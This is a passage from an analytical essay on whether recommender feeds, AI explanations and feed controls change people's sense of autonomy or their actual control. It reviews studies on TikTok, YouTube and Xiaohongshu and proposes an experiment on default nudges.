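Requiring a tap raised the agency rating by about 0.7 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. Making the feed stop from time to time had no significant effect. The time estimates varied so much from person to person that they show little. Participants could also see exactly what had changed, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

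In all four versions, TikTok chose which video came next. The tap gave people a little more control over whether and when a video played, but none over the order. A higher rating therefore doesn't show that people had more say over what the feed offered them. The usual feed's lower rating is also hard to call a loss that people wanted to avoid, because they preferred the version that stopped occasionally to the one that needed a tap for every video. One participant said they opened TikTok to be carried along.

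### Explanations and the feeling of ownership

In one study, people who read detailed explanations of an AI system's recommendations felt slightly less ownership of their decisions, even though companies and regulators often propose explanations as a way to return control to users. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mostly in business, a set of imagined business decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. Half saw only a brief recommendation, and half also saw six to eight reasons for it. They then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision". The average rating was 3.84 with the brief version and 3.73 with the detailed one, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations.

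This result is fragile, although the paper calls it robust. The students saw ten decisions, but the paper reports tests on six, and the difference was significant in only two. It gives no significance test for the overall difference, although the averages imply a p-value of about 0.02. When the students rated their autonomy again at the end, the two groups were practically identical, at 3.38 and 3.37. The effect was not significant in any age group, and it was about as large as ever in the small group over 25, although the paper says it disappeared among students aged 23 to 25. The reference list also has problems, including an identifier ending in 1234567 that looks like a placeholder.

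The finding is tentative and should be tested again with real decisions. It does fit one pattern in the experiments on defaults, where explanations lowered the autonomy people expected in imagined choices, but the explained default had no detectable effect on people making real ones.

Detailed explanations might give people more ownership of a decision even if they make them feel less. Suppose the traveller's assistant proposes a hotel in Porto and lists seven reasons, including that it is near a nightclub district. She sees that this is a reason against it and asks for another hotel. According to the reasons-based account of authorship, the list has increased her part in the decision, although she may feel that the assistant did most of the thinking. If she instead feels outclassed by the list and approves the hotel, that feeling is accurate. The students' ratings can't distinguish these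 cases, because the researchers didn't test whether people given more reasons were better at rejecting bad recommendations.

### Controls that people can see and controls that work

A slider or a "not interested" button can make people feel more in control, but they only have more control if using it changes what they are shown. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested control settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. The settings acted as placebos because people can't easily tell from a feed what it would have contained under another setting.

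We should be cautious about favourable reactions to new controls. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about a mock version of TikTok with an unusually detailed control panel. Users could adjust how far the feed relied on five kinds of data, such as their search history or their friends' activity. An icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most to its selection, and a diary linked users' actions to changes in their feed. Wu and colleagues report that these features helped people understand how their actions affected recommendations and made them trust the system more. But the panel was a simulation built to prompt discussion, with no working recommender behind it. The interviews show that people want controls like these, but not whether using them would give people a feed they liked better.

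Real platforms also offer controls, and the evidence on whether they work is mixed. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation used data from volunteers' browsers and reported that even the best of YouTube's feedback tools prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations it studied. A later audit with automated accounts found that the "Not interested" button removed most videos on an unwanted topic from the home page. The audits used different methods and definitions of "unwanted", so they may both be right. A button that works well for removing one clearly defined topic can still work badly for someone whose dislikes are harder to infer.

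Some users have concluded that "not interested" buttons do little. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese recommendation platforms. All of them complained of repetitive feeds, but only three tried marking posts as "not interested", and one of those said the feed just replaced the posts with more of the same category. Users often wanted something different but couldn't say what, and a button for rejecting posts is of limited help with that.

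Xie and Qi, who work at the social platform Xiaohongshu, built an assistant that describes a user's feed and suggests ways to change it. It might tell a user that her feed is about 75 per cent food and fashion and that she tends to pause on travel posts, then offer three or four directions to click on. In a laboratory study with 28 people, users of the assistant explored an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves. The median user of the assistant typed nothing, while the median user of the chat typed 73 characters. Xie and Qi say the assistant doesn't undermine people's sense of control. They describe the user's role as "editor, not author", which seems right, because she has more influence over her feed than someone who can only scroll but mostly chooses among directions the software suggests.

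People have to find controls before they can use them. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) searched the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn for what they call transparency cues. These are parts of the interface that explain a platform's selections, disclose where something came from or let the user respond. They found 210 cues, 114 of them about recommendations and ranking. Only 10 of those 114, or 9 per cent, appeared where the user sees the recommendation, compared with 36 per cent of the cues about advertisements. Cues of all kinds in settings pages typically took four taps to reach.

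Guo and Wei found that 86 per cent of the cues that let people do something gave no information about what the action would change or for how long. A user who presses "see less" may not know whether she has hidden one post, a topic or an account, or how long the choice will last. Guo and Wei suggest that such buttons may create a sense of agency without letting people check their effects. They didn't study users, and their percentages may not hold later or elsewhere because apps change often and differ between accounts.

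Researchers could separate the feeling of control from a control's actual effect by randomly varying whether people see the control and whether it changes the ranking. If people rate themselves as more in control whenever they see it, even when it does nothing, the ratings mainly reflect its presence. If the ratings rise only when it works, people can tell a working control from one that does nothing. The researchers would also need to know what each person wanted from the feed, since a control can change the ranking without bringing it closer to what that person wants.

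### Two readings of an unchanged rating

When someone's choice changes but her autonomy rating doesn't, she may have lost nothing she values. She may have had no preference, be glad of the outcome, or think a choice is her own as long as she could have refused. The default in the survey left people as able to refuse as before, so if that is what they mean by autonomy, their ratings were correct. She may also have lost something but can't tell, because she doesn't know what she would have chosen otherwise.

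The first reading is plausible for small choices. People's willingness to follow nudges they know about gives it some support, as does the search experiment in which $1 was enough to get many people to use Bing for two weeks. Participants who had the default explained to them reported as much autonomy as anyone else, but this is weak support because the default had so little effect that hardly any of them can have been steered.

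There is also evidence that people can lose control without noticing. Many people who closed cookie banners, for instance, wrongly thought they had refused tracking. In their interviews, Xie and Qi tested their assistant on a feed in which they had deliberately drawn about 80 per cent of the posts from two or three categories. After browsing it for five minutes, one participant was surprised to learn how skewed it was. This is only one person's remark, but a skew that crude should have been easy to notice.

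The two readings can also be true of different people in the same experiment, and an average can't show how many belong to each group. Michaelsen and Sunstein, in *Default Nudges*, describe information about how people experience defaults as very scarce, so there is room for an experiment designed to tell the readings apart. It might go like this:

1. A week beforehand, people answer a long list of questions about what they would choose in various situations and how much they would care. Some of the choices involve real money.
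2. The researchers then offer them one of these choices for real. At random, each person sees a default that matches her earlier answer, a default that contradicts it, or no default.
3. She rates her autonomy and her satisfaction.
4. The researchers show her what she said a week earlier and how the default affects people's choices. She rates her autonomy again, then makes the choice afresh with nothing selected.

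The people to watch are those who ended up with an option they had said they didn't want.

| What the researchers measure | If nothing of value was lost | If the loss was not felt |
|---|---|---|
| First autonomy rating | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rating after learning about the default | Unchanged | Lower |
| Fresh choice | They keep the option or don't care | They return to their earlier answer |

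The experiment needs the group with no default because some people will change their minds during the week anyway. Everyone should also read an equally detailed explanation, including those whose default matched their earlier answer. Otherwise a lower second rating might only mean that people dislike reading about nudges, as they seemed to in the imagined choices.

Knowing in advance who is likely to have been steered would also make the experiment much more sensitive. Suppose a default changes the choices of 16 per cent of people and lowers those people's autonomy ratings by 0.3 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this by comparing whole-group averages, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group. If they could compare only the people whose choices the default would change, they would need about 75 in each group.

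The same design would be harder to use on a feed. Researchers could ask people what they want to see, but someone who has used the feed for years may have got many of her wishes from it. The imaginary viewer who got her taste for celebrity gossip from a platform would say she wants gossip, choose it again when asked again, and rate her autonomy highly throughout, so the researchers would conclude that she had lost nothing. To check that conclusion, they would need a record of what she wanted before she joined and a group of similar people who spent the same years with a different feed.
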